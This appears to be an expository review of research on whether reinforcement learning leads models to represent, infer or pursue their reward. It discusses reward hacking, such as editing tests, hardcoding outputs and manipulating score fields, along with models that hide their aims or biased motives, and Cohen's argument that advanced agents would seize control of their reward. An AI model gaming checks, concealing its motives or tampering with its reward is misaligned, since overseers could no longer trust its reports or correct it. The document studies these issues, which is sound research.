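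The probe had partly learned to score style. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the reward in a new training run, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. By the end, every response contained at least three of seven markers of orderly reasoning, such as "step by step" or "therefore", compared with 15% of responses from the model trained on the real grader. Careful-looking work was associated with correct answers in the probe's training data, and the new policy produced work that looked careful but was usually wrong.

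Reinforcement learning may also not have created these estimates. The Countdown probe already scored above 0.9 before reinforcement learning, and a probe fitted then still scored 0.953 on the later model. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) traced the parts of a model that check its answers and found similar parts in the base model before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes read correctness much better in a reasoning model than in its non-reasoning counterpart, but suggests that the improvement came from supervised training on long chains of reasoning. A model can evidently learn to judge its answers without any reward, from text in which people check their work.

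### A direction for good and bad outcomes

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, built a maze out of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, because arithmetic has standards of success that a model has already learned before this training. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and receipts were neutral. After training several models on the maze, they averaged the activations on moves that led to each kind of tile and subtracted the averages for the other kinds to get a reward direction and a punishment direction.

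The two directions were close to opposite in the layer where they were most opposed, with a cosine of −0.947 (−1 means exactly opposite), but the average over all layers was only −0.21. Steering with the punishment direction on tasks unrelated to the maze made the models report feeling worse, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and repeatedly abandon lines of reasoning. The reward direction had the reverse effects. Both directions also had these effects in models that had never seen the maze, so Han and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had used an existing representation of how well things are going for the system's goals. They call this representation functional welfare and do not claim that the models experience anything.

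In one respect, the maze gives the best evidence that a model can come to represent a fact about its reward internally. The effects were the same when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward. Han also reports, in his summary of *How's it going?*, that the axis distinguishes good from bad maze outcomes in trained models but not in untrained ones. Training has therefore connected an arbitrary symbol to the model's general representation of success.

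Another control weakens the case that this sense is about reward. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. A trained model habitually heads for the rewarded tile, and that habit may be enough to produce the effects. The axis also tracks correctness on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. These results fit a representation of general success better than a record of the reward the training code assigned. When a reader asked whether the directions track the total reward of a path through the maze, Han replied that he did not know but expected them to separate high-reward from low-reward paths.

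Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, looked for a link to future reward in a smaller maze. They repeated the original training on a four-billion-weight model and reproduced the near-opposite directions. They then fitted a direction that separated good from bad outcomes and measured how much it helped predict the remaining reward, beyond what position and progress already predicted. This direction contributed 3% of the variance explained by all their predictors together before training, and 38% after. The model's behavior also came to depend on it more. Removing the direction reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad news by 2% before training and 19% after.

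This is the clearest sign in these studies that reinforcement learning strengthened an internal estimate of future reward, though it comes from one training run. A second run with smaller batches raised the share to only 9%. In Li and colleagues' maze, the prompt also stated what each tile was worth, so the model could work out the coming reward from its context.

Their other tests show that the direction partly reflects what the model was told to expect, not just the outcome. In this maze, an unavoidable wind carried the agent to a good or bad tile, and in some episodes a message announced which it would be three moves ahead. The researchers replayed transcripts from those episodes with only the announcement changed, so that a good landing followed a warning of a bad one, or the reverse. In the untrained model, this edit eliminated the average gap in the direction's value between good and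 bad outcomes, measured one turn after the landing. Changing the report of where the agent landed removed only 18% of the gap. After reinforcement learning, changing the announcement still removed 70%. The direction's value would therefore be a poor guide to what the agent actually earned.

### Telling reward apart from correctness and formatting

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, searched for features that rose along with the reward, without choosing in advance what to look for. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained one autoencoder on all the checkpoints together, which let them follow the same feature throughout training.

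Most of the features that grew in step with the reward concerned formatting. One that fires on paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward, and two that fire on new lines and section markings had correlations of 0.88. These correlations compare averages across checkpoints, so any feature that grew steadily during training would correlate strongly, whether or not it was more active on answers that earned more reward.

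Formatting mattered because the grader rewarded only correct answers inside a box or a pair of tags. Before training, the model reached the right answer 27.5% of the time but received the reward only 5% of the time, because it usually left out the wrapper. After training, those figures were 30.8% and 17.5%, so in this run the model had mostly learned to format answers it could already find. When Du and colleagues added the amplified features to the original model's activations, it reproduced the gain in reward, mainly by supplying the wrapper.

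Because many right answers earned nothing, a grader like this one can separate three kinds of feature that usually rise and fall together:

| Answer | Reward | Correctness feature | Formatting feature | Reward feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with wrapper | 1 | High | High | High |
| Right, no wrapper | 0 | High | Low | Low |
| Wrong, with wrapper | 0 | Low | High | Low |
| Wrong, no wrapper | 0 | Low | Low | Low |

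A feature that fit the last column might mean only that the model had done what the prompt requested. A stricter test would train two copies of a model on the same prompts with graders that disagree, such as one that requires the wrapper and one that penalizes it, and then run both copies on identical finished answers. A feature that followed each copy's own grader would contain information about that copy's reward, not just about the text. The emoji swap in the maze comes closest to this test, but the rewarded tile was still the habitual choice. Separating reward from habit would require answers that the grader rewards but the policy rarely gives.

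### What models can report about their own habits

Researchers can also ask a model what it has learned. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that followed an unstated policy and found that the models could sometimes describe it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to write insecure code that could state, "The code I write is insecure". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights can produce this ability, and that adding a single direction to the activations reproduces the full behavioral effect. Perhaps training strengthens one existing concept, such as carelessness, which then affects both what the model does and how it describes itself.

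Models trained by reinforcement learning often don't mention habits that training rewarded in their written reasoning. The preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?* used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter chat model to judge loan applications. The grader counted it correct to approve every Canadian and reject every American. After training, the model followed this rule on about 99.5% of new applications, but its written reasoning never gave nationality as a factor.

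The model's reasoning had still changed. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it described a yearly shortfall of $1,090 as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American. When the researchers then switched the nationality in the prompt but kept the written reasoning fixed, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so nationality affected the decision mostly by biasing the reasoning.

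The update rule makes this less surprising. Training can reinforce only text that the policy samples, and this model had probably almost never written that an applicant deserved a loan for being Canadian. It could already write slanted arguments about income, and those that ended in the right verdict earned the reward. When the researchers tried other criteria, training tended to make the model cite a criterion more often if citing it had coincided with right answers before training, and less often if it had not.

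Other experiments show the same gap. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used GRPO to train a small model on multiple-choice questions with hints in the prompt. The model scored 98% with the hints and 38% without them, but never mentioned the hints in its reasoning. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose fine-tuning models, before reinforcement learning, to acknowledge when such a cue influences them.

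These findings don't contradict those of Betley and colleagues, who questioned models about their behavior instead of reading their reasoning during a task. A model whose reasoning never mentions nationality in a loan decision might still report the pattern if asked about it afterward.

### From a habit to the grader behind it

If the loan model did say, "I approve Canadians and reject Americans," this would be accurate self-knowledge, but it would leave the reward largely unknown. The grader gave up to 2 points for the right verdict, half a point for correct layout and half a point for a valid answer, and the model's description includes none of those amounts. The same habit could have come from a reward model that had learned human raters' prejudices, or from supervised fine-tuning on biased decisions, with no reward at all.

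The model could try to infer from its habit of favoring Canadians that somebody probably rewarded it for doing so. This inference also depends on beliefs about how developers train models, and it can be wrong. The grader rewarded the CoinRun agent from earlier for getting the coin, but the agent always ran to the right. If the agent could have described this habit, the natural guess would have been that the grader rewarded running to the right.

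In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models better at reporting what they had learned. They made hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-weight model and fine-tuned each to have a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one adapter, a small set of added weights, so that any copy with it attached would describe its own behavior when asked. A further training stage favored accurate reports over invented ones.

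The adapter also worked on models unlike those used to train it. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to disclose them. An AI agent investigating these models identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. A model's weights evidently contain information about its habits that its ordinary responses don't disclose. The reports produced with the adapter also include false alarms. When the adapter was attached to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33% of their responses described this or similar behavior, but so did 16% of responses from comparable AuditBench models.

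The adapter did much worse on reward. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model whose developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that aim. The model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it. It never disclosed that it was optimizing for reward-model scores, the aim that connected those behaviors.

A result from the same study suggests a reason. The researchers tested models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter attached, most of these models revealed at least once that they would comply with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. The researchers point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, so the models had never learned to produce it. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the reward is even further from what the model learns to produce, because it doesn't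 appear in any message.

The adapter learned from descriptions of behavior, which gave it little training in describing graders. Researchers could train another adapter on models paired with descriptions of the graders used to train them, then test whether it identifies new graders. It could succeed only where different graders had changed the models' weights in different ways.

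## What changes when reward, or a sign of it, can be observed

A policy that can read its past rewards may adapt to a new grader within a few steps, with no change to its weights, whereas one that cannot read its reward adapts only through further training.

### A bandit whose payoffs swap

The essayist Gwern Branwen illustrates this difference with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and REINFORCE trains a small network to choose between them. The network has no input, so it can only hold a fixed probability for each lever, and it learns to pull left. If training then stops and someone swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left.

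Resuming the training fixes this only slowly. Let a single weight $w$ control the probability $p$ of pulling left, as in the earlier example about 91, and suppose that training had raised $p$ to 99%. After the swap, only a pull on the right lever earns anything, and the average change per episode is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w] = -\alpha\, p\,(1-p)$$

The factor $1-p$ is how often the network tries the right lever. When $p$ is 99%, this happens about once in a hundred episodes. With a learning rate of 0.1, a network that followed the average update would need about 1,080 episodes to get back to choosing both levers equally often. If the earlier training had raised $p$ to 99.9%, it would need about 10,100 episodes.

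Branwen then replaces this network with a recurrent one, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and feeds it the history of its rewards. Its weights stay frozen, but after a swap it pulls the wrong lever a few times, say five, and then abruptly changes to the other one. He explains that the delay occurs because the network needs enough evidence to overcome a low prior probability that a swap has just happened.

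A short calculation shows where such a number comes from. Suppose that the good lever pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that there is a 1% chance of a swap before each pull. A failure on the left lever is four times as likely if left is now the bad lever, so each failure multiplies the odds of that by four. An ideal learner that began certain that left was good would reason as follows:

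| Failures in a row on the left lever | Probability that left is now the bad lever |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 77% |

It should change levers after the fourth failure. If swaps happened only once in a thousand pulls, it should wait for a fifth.

### How training produces a learner

The recurrent network gets this ability from the same kind of training. One episode now consists of many pulls, with swaps at unpredictable times, and the policy's choice at each step depends on its earlier choices $a$ and rewards $r$:

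$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

The total reward $R$ still multiplies the update, but the policy now also receives the individual rewards as inputs. A network that responds to a run of zeros by changing levers collects more reward over the episode, so training makes that response more likely. Training has then produced a second learning process, which runs inside the network and needs no further updates. Researchers call this meta-learning.

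The swaps during training are essential. If the left lever had always given the reward, a network that always pulled left would have received the maximum reward, and training would not have favored a network that used its reward inputs.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) traces this research to two papers from 2016. Laskin and colleagues later named the ability in-context reinforcement learning. They trained a network on bandits and tested it on new ones in which the opposite levers were best. The network still improved as it gathered experience, so it could not simply have memorized which levers were best during training.

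Branwen concludes that a policy gradient can produce a system that optimizes reward, and presents this as an objection to Turner's thesis that reward is not the optimization target. The bandit shows that a trained network can use reward as information. It is weaker evidence about the network's goal, because a simple rule, such as "change levers after four zeros", would produce nearly the same behavior. Branwen himself points out that once someone has found a simple rule like this, it can replace a model of the environment that takes more computation.

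He also suggests that a network might not need reward inputs at all. Training changes the weights after each episode, so the weights contain a trace of recent rewards. If training continued through enough swaps, a large network might eventually need only a few updates to flip its choice. Suppose $w$ is the product of two weights, $k$ and $v$. An update moves $v$ in proportion to $k$, and each change in $v$ changes $w$ by $k$ times as much. With $k = 10$, the same reward moves $w$ a hundred times as far through $v$ as it would if $k$ were 1.

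Branwen compares this to MAML, which trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps will adapt it to a new task. MAML calculates how well the network will perform after those steps. An ordinary policy gradient calculates only how to improve the current episode, so nothing in its update rule directly favors weights that change quickly. Branwen's suggestion remains a possibility, but it could not help a deployed model whose weights no longer change.

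### Language models that read their scores

A language model can read its past rewards if someone puts them in the prompt. Song and colleagues had models attempt the same problem repeatedly. Each new prompt contained the model's earlier attempts, with the word "Reward" and a number after each scored part.

One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts each when the prompts alternated between asking for something new and asking for an improvement on the best-scoring attempts. Independent sampling solved 49%, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick out the best samples.

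In this test, GPT-4.1 produced the displayed rewards itself, using a different prompt to rate from 0 to 3 how likely each step was to lead to 24. Because these ratings were its own and not the true scores, the model could use them to search better but could not learn anything from them about an outside grader.

Other tests did use outside scores. ScienceWorld is a text game about school science experiments that gives points for completing subgoals. Showing the model its rewards in this game beat the other methods by about 20%. In another test, the model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, scored by overlap with the real ones. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while scores from independent sampling soon leveled off. Across the main tasks, models did worse without the rewards, and also when they could see only their last three attempts.

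Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that the reward numbers contributed much less. They gave a nine-billion-parameter model its past attempts at programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks with true rewards, random rewards, reversed rewards (the best attempts had the lowest scores) or no rewards. The model outperformed independent sampling by a similar amount in all four conditions. Reversing the rewards made it only slightly worse, and only on the programming problems.

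Kwon and colleagues then showed six models fixed sets of attempts at programming problems. Of 360 model-problem pairs, 147 improved on independent sampling, but true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of these. This count is less informative than it seems, because ties were counted against the reward and many of the pairs were probably ties. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still have come out on top in about a third of the 147, or 49.

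Their most precise test measured how often a model copied a program from its prompt. Each prompt contained ten earlier programs, and the researchers tracked the ones with the lowest and highest scores:

| Rewards shown | Copies of the worst program | Copies of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True, except for the tracked program's, which is reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

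Every change is in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, so the rewards do affect the model's output. But moving the best program to the end of the list raised the copying rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, far more than any change to its reward did. Telling the model to try something different barely reduced copying from the list as a whole.

The disagreement may be partly due to model size. Kwon and colleagues tested no models with more than 100 billion weights, while Song and colleagues used some larger ones. The tasks also differed. A model may write better code after seeing several attempts at the same problem, whatever their scores, but it could not have predicted the wording of an abstract it had not seen.

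Bandit tasks suggest that language models lack much of the recurrent network's flexibility. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model meant to stand in for human participants in psychology experiments. One lever paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the payoffs reversed after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the lever that now paid more, and in some runs did not shift at all.

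In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 almost always began with the option labeled X, and an early win made them stay with it. When one option was better, they found it but then seldom checked the other. This would reduce their reward if the payoffs later changed.

Models do better when each piece of feedback is unambiguous. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without notice and the player learns only whether each match is correct. Most models found the first rule faster than people did and adapted more strongly to feedback. But the models other than DeepSeek made most of their errors by sticking with an approach that no longer worked.

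### Why an agent might tamper with its reward

An agent that learns from observed reward may also try to infer where the reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this would lead a sufficiently advanced agent to take control of the process that delivers the reward.

Their example is a magic box that correctly reports how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. Developers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent could form. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records.

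As long as nothing blocks the camera, both hypotheses fit every past reward equally well. The agent can separate them by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera:

| | Box | Camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper in the way | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has now recorded a reward that the distal hypothesis cannot explain. No experiment could refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write, more generally, that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

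After the test, the agent would choose actions that keep a high number in front of the camera. The danger, Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder, is that however secure the camera was, the agent could always use more energy to protect it from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

The argument needs six assumptions:

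1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias toward the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It would beat humans in a contest for that control.

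The second and fourth assumptions involve a comparison of costs and benefits. Let $q$ be the probability the agent gives to the proximal hypothesis, $g$ the extra reward per step from controlling the camera, $N$ the number of steps left, and $c$ the cost of the test. The test is roughly worth doing if

$$q\,g\,N > c$$

If the odds are even, the extra reward is 0.6 per step and 1,000 steps remain, the expected gain is 300, while a test that wasted one step would lose at most 1. But Cohen also describes an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. If the proximal hypothesis is the unlikely one, the expected gain is about three billionths, so the agent should not run the test.

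Cohen accepts that several of the assumptions can fail. He expects the third assumption to fail for an agent that only plays chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game. He has also designed an agent that violates the second, because it plans for the worst outcome it considers plausible and defers to a human when every option looks bad. The fifth could fail for a physically isolated agent that cares only about rewards received before its human operator leaves the room.

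### The reply to "models don't get reward"

An interviewer asked Cohen about Ringer's objection that training selects models by their reward, so a model need not treat reward as part of its world. Cohen replied that people should set the word "reward" aside and look at what the agent treats as evidence about its goal. His example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what counts as success in each game, which it can learn only from something it observes, such as the score. It could then interfere with its view of the score, just as the other agent could hold paper in front of the camera. For a chatbot, the evidence might be a user typing "perfect, that's great".

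This is a good reply for agents that must discover their goal as they act. The recurrent bandit network is a simple example, and a harmless one, since it can only pull left or right. But the reply does not show that every model trained by a policy gradient works this way. When a prompt fully specifies the task and grading happens after the model has finished, the model may never need to treat an observation as evidence about its goal.

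### What the argument loses without the observation

Suppose a language model writes code and a grader runs hidden tests after each episode. The distal hypothesis is now that the model is rewarded for working code, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is rewarded for anything that makes the test program report a pass.

The agent with the camera starts with a record of past rewards and notices that both hypotheses fit it. The language model has no such record in its context, and it cannot tell from its weights which hypothesis is correct, because both assign the same rewards to ordinary attempts.

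The model could still carry out the test, for instance by altering the test program during an episode. If the grader returned a 1, the update would make this alteration more likely in later episodes. But the model would never see the 1, so it could not learn from the test which hypothesis was right. Training could therefore teach it to tamper by trial and error without giving it any beliefs about reward. It would learn only the kinds of tampering it happened to try, or ones similar enough for the habit to generalize, whereas the agent with the camera could go from one successful test to a completely new plan.

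Other steps could still hold if the model had beliefs about its reward from another source, such as documents about how companies train models. It could form both hypotheses without a record of its own rewards and judge one more plausible. It could plan under that uncertainty, and would be just as able to act on the plan without observing its reward.

Cohen has considered an agent that stops seeing its rewards and knows it, but still tries to maximize them. Such an agent has no incentive to run the test, since it could never read the result. Instead, it should choose the action with the best average reward across the two hypotheses, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose its options are worth the following:

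| Option | Reward if distal is true | Reward if proximal is true | Average if proximal is 50% likely | Average if proximal is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tamper | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Do both | 0.85 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.865 |

This agent does the task in either case, and it also tampers if it considers the proximal hypothesis more than one-third likely. Because the reward is hidden, the agent can no longer test that hypothesis, so its behavior depends on what it already believed. An agent that strongly believed the proximal hypothesis would tamper without ever having seen a reward.

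### Test results, error messages and displayed scores

Many deployed agents observe signs of their training reward but not the reward itself. A coding agent, for example, never reads its reward, but it runs tests, reads error messages and sometimes sees a score. During training, these observations were part of its context and often correlated with the reward.

A policy gradient can teach a model to use such signals without teaching it anything about graders. Suppose a test suite reports three failures. Attempts in which the model fixes the failures earn more reward than attempts in which it stops, so training strengthens the habit of fixing them. After deployment, there is no more reward, but the model still sees the test output and responds to it. The output now guides the model's behavior much as the reward inputs guided the recurrent network.

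Observing reward, or a sign of it, can make an agent more adaptable. Cohen expects agents that see no reward after deployment to be of limited use in some settings, because they cannot correct a wrong guess about their goal. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. If it had learned to use a displayed score, it could have noticed that running to the right no longer raised the score.

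A signal is a better substitute for reward the more closely the two agree. If the agent runs exactly the tests that the grader will run, the result removes almost all of its uncertainty about its reward. More often, the agent has some visible tests and the grader uses hidden ones. Suppose that half of the agent's attempts pass the visible tests, and that the hidden tests are passed by 90% of those attempts but only 2% of the attempts that fail the visible tests. The visible result then provides about 0.69 bits of information about the reward, out of almost one bit of uncertainty.

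That agreement holds only for the attempts the agent used to make. If it starts hardcoding the expected outputs, every attempt will pass the visible tests. The results will look better than before, but because they are always the same, they will provide no information about the reward.

A displayed score can mislead even when it is accurate. If four attempts in a GRPO group score 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the first has an advantage of −1.41, so training makes it less likely. A model that saw only its own score of 0.8 might mistake it for success.

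Models can also learn to raise the signal instead of doing the task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with deliberate flaws, including one where the model could change an exposed score field. Models often learned to exploit the flaws, for example by manipulating the score field or overstating how often their answers were correct. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so someone monitoring only that would not have noticed the exploits. Models could learn these exploits by trial and error, without any belief that the score field was their reward.

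An agent that can read test results can also perform something like the experiment with the paper. It can edit a test, run the suite again and see whether the test now passes. But the result does not reveal what the grader will do:

| What the grader runs | Output the agent reads | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The edited tests | All tests passed | 1 |
| A clean copy of the original tests | All tests passed | 0 |

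The agent learns that it can control the output, which it could have predicted from the code. To find out whether it can also control the reward, it would have to see the grader's verdict.

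## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

Cohen and colleagues predict that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control its reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning will probably not produce an agent that cares about reward above all else.

### What Turner claims

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is about agents he calls reward optimizers. Such an agent earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, a coding model that optimizes reward would choose a broken program that the grader passes over a working one that the grader fails. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. Ordinary training rarely presents this choice, because the grader usually passes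 working programs and fails broken ones.

Turner's first claim is that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He still expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, as he thinks some people do, but predicts that other motives will be stronger. The word "intrinsically" also leaves room for a model that seeks reward only as a means, for instance so that developers will deploy it, although its choices might fit the definition of a reward optimizer.

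The second claim is that a reward function does not express goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, but in Turner's account reward is a schedule of reinforcement. It shapes an agent's habits of thought whether or not the numbers match anything its designers value.

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly from sampled results, without using a model of the environment to plan for reward. Turner agrees that other designs could behave differently. For example, he thinks AIXI, a theoretical agent that calculates which actions will bring the most reward, would kill people and then reward itself forever.

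### The argument in six premises

Turner imagines a person who trains an agent to put trash in a can by pressing a button each time it does so. The press triggers the weight update. His argument about this agent comes down to the following premises:

1. An update makes the agent's recent actions more likely, largely by strengthening the computations that led to them.
2. Early in training, those computations concern the task. The agent acts because it recognizes trash, not because it expects someone to press a button.
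3. Training cannot reinforce thoughts about reward in an agent that does not yet have any.
4. By the time the agent understands what the button does, it already has motives concerning trash.
5. Those motives give it no reason to press the button itself. Pressing would train it to press more, and it would then put away less trash.
6. The agent learns only from what it does, so if it avoids the button, training never reinforces pressing it.

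It follows that reward will not become the agent's main motive. But Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the agent might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

Turner weakened two of the premises in November 2022. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he withdrew this as a general description of policy gradients. He also qualified the third premise, which he had stated outright. In the revised essay, he allows that an agent might merely predict that pizza will be rewarding, and that training might then connect this prediction to the routine for eating. He now describes an agent that already acts for the sake of reward as taking the most direct path to becoming a reward optimizer, but not the only one.

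### What an update can strengthen

A small model shows why the revision matters. Let an agent pick up a piece of trash with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where

$$z = w_T f_T + w_R f_R$$

Here $f_T$ is 1 when the agent recognizes trash, $f_R$ is how strongly it expects a reward for picking the trash up, and the weights $w_T$ and $w_R$ set how much each affects its choice. If the agent picks up the trash and the advantage is $A$, the policy gradient changes the weights by

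$$\Delta w_T = \alpha A (1-p) f_T, \qquad \Delta w_R = \alpha A (1-p) f_R$$

If the agent expects nothing about reward, $f_R$ is zero, so $w_R$ stays the same however large the advantage is. This is the third premise. But if $f_R$ is 1 whenever the agent sees trash, both weights grow by the same amount, even if $w_R$ began at zero. The expectation therefore only has to be present, whether or not it has motivated anything before.

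Suppose both weights start at zero, the learning rate and the advantage are 1, and the agent picks up the trash. Each weight rises to 0.5, and the probability of picking up the next piece rises from 50% to 73%. If $w_R$ also affects the agent's other choices, the agent is now drawn as strongly to a reward that involves no trash as to trash that offers no reward.

Training could even create the expectation. If $f_R$ depends on some further weight $\varphi$, the update to that weight is

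$$\Delta \varphi = \alpha A (1-p)\, w_R\, \frac{\partial f_R}{\partial \varphi}$$

This is zero as long as $w_R$ is exactly zero, so if an agent neither expects reward nor acts on such expectations, training doesn't push it toward either. Real networks start with small random weights, which are rarely exactly zero, so the outcome depends on which computations grow fastest.

The factor $1-p$ favors habits learned first. Once habit leads the agent to pick up trash 99% of the time, $1-p$ is 0.01, and a successful pickup moves the weights only a fiftieth as much as it did at 50%. Turner similarly says that simple habits learned early can leave little gradient for later alternatives. Early habits are least protected on hard tasks, where the agent keeps failing and has more to gain from a new way of choosing.

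Turner also asks why anyone would expect an agent to think about reward early on. He points out that if the agent works in a room with blue walls, nobody expects it to put trash away in order to make the walls blue. In the small model, however, a computation that recognizes blue walls would gain weight as quickly as one that recognizes trash, until the agent trained in a room of another color. An expectation of reward, by contrast, could apply in every room and on every task. Turner concedes part of this. If the agent trains on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them could reinforce thinking about reward, while each would reinforce its own skills only narrowly.

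### High reward with another aim

An agent can earn reward without learning to pursue what is being rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent trained on the game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to that wall. Højmark and colleagues still open their 2026 study with this experiment.

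The researchers had trained the agent with PPO, so they could also look at its value function. Across 950 images, the predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The predicted value was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept running right and went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Training on the same rewards had produced a policy that moved right and a value function that assigned high value to positions near the wall, and neither singled out the coin.

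In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had learned to pursue keys, which were useful only for opening chests.

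These results refute the idea that an agent must learn to pursue what it was rewarded for. They are weaker evidence about whether agents become reward optimizers, because the tests only separated one feature of the game from another, such as the coin from the right-hand wall. A test of Turner's definition would have to separate the coin from the points it earns. These agents had also learned only from images of simple games, so there is little reason to think they had a concept of reward to pursue.

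### The selection objection

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, raised the main objection in the discussion of Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor the first policy over time.

A model can gain an advantage by predicting the grader's verdict because the grader is imperfect. For example, hidden tests might reject correct programs that print an extra blank line, or human raters might prefer confident answers to accurate ones. A model that optimizes only for doing the task well will sometimes lose points it could have earned by predicting the verdict.

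Turner replies partly by analogy with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who primarily want to spread their genes. Selecting for something therefore does not guarantee an agent that pursues it. This rebuts a claim of certainty, but Christiano claimed only a tendency. He added that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. The two cases also differ in an important way, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have attached a desire to, whereas a trained model might have a concept of reward.

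Turner next replies that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as strongly. Christiano considers such a perfect correlation an extremely strong condition, since it requires a grader that agrees perfectly with the task. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, made the same point about human feedback, arguing that a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest.

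Small disagreements between the task and the grader may or may not be enough to correct an agent's imperfect aim. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going to it. But in a maze game, where they varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region around one corner, the agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large, even though doing so no longer led straight to the cheese.

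### What gradient descent can reach

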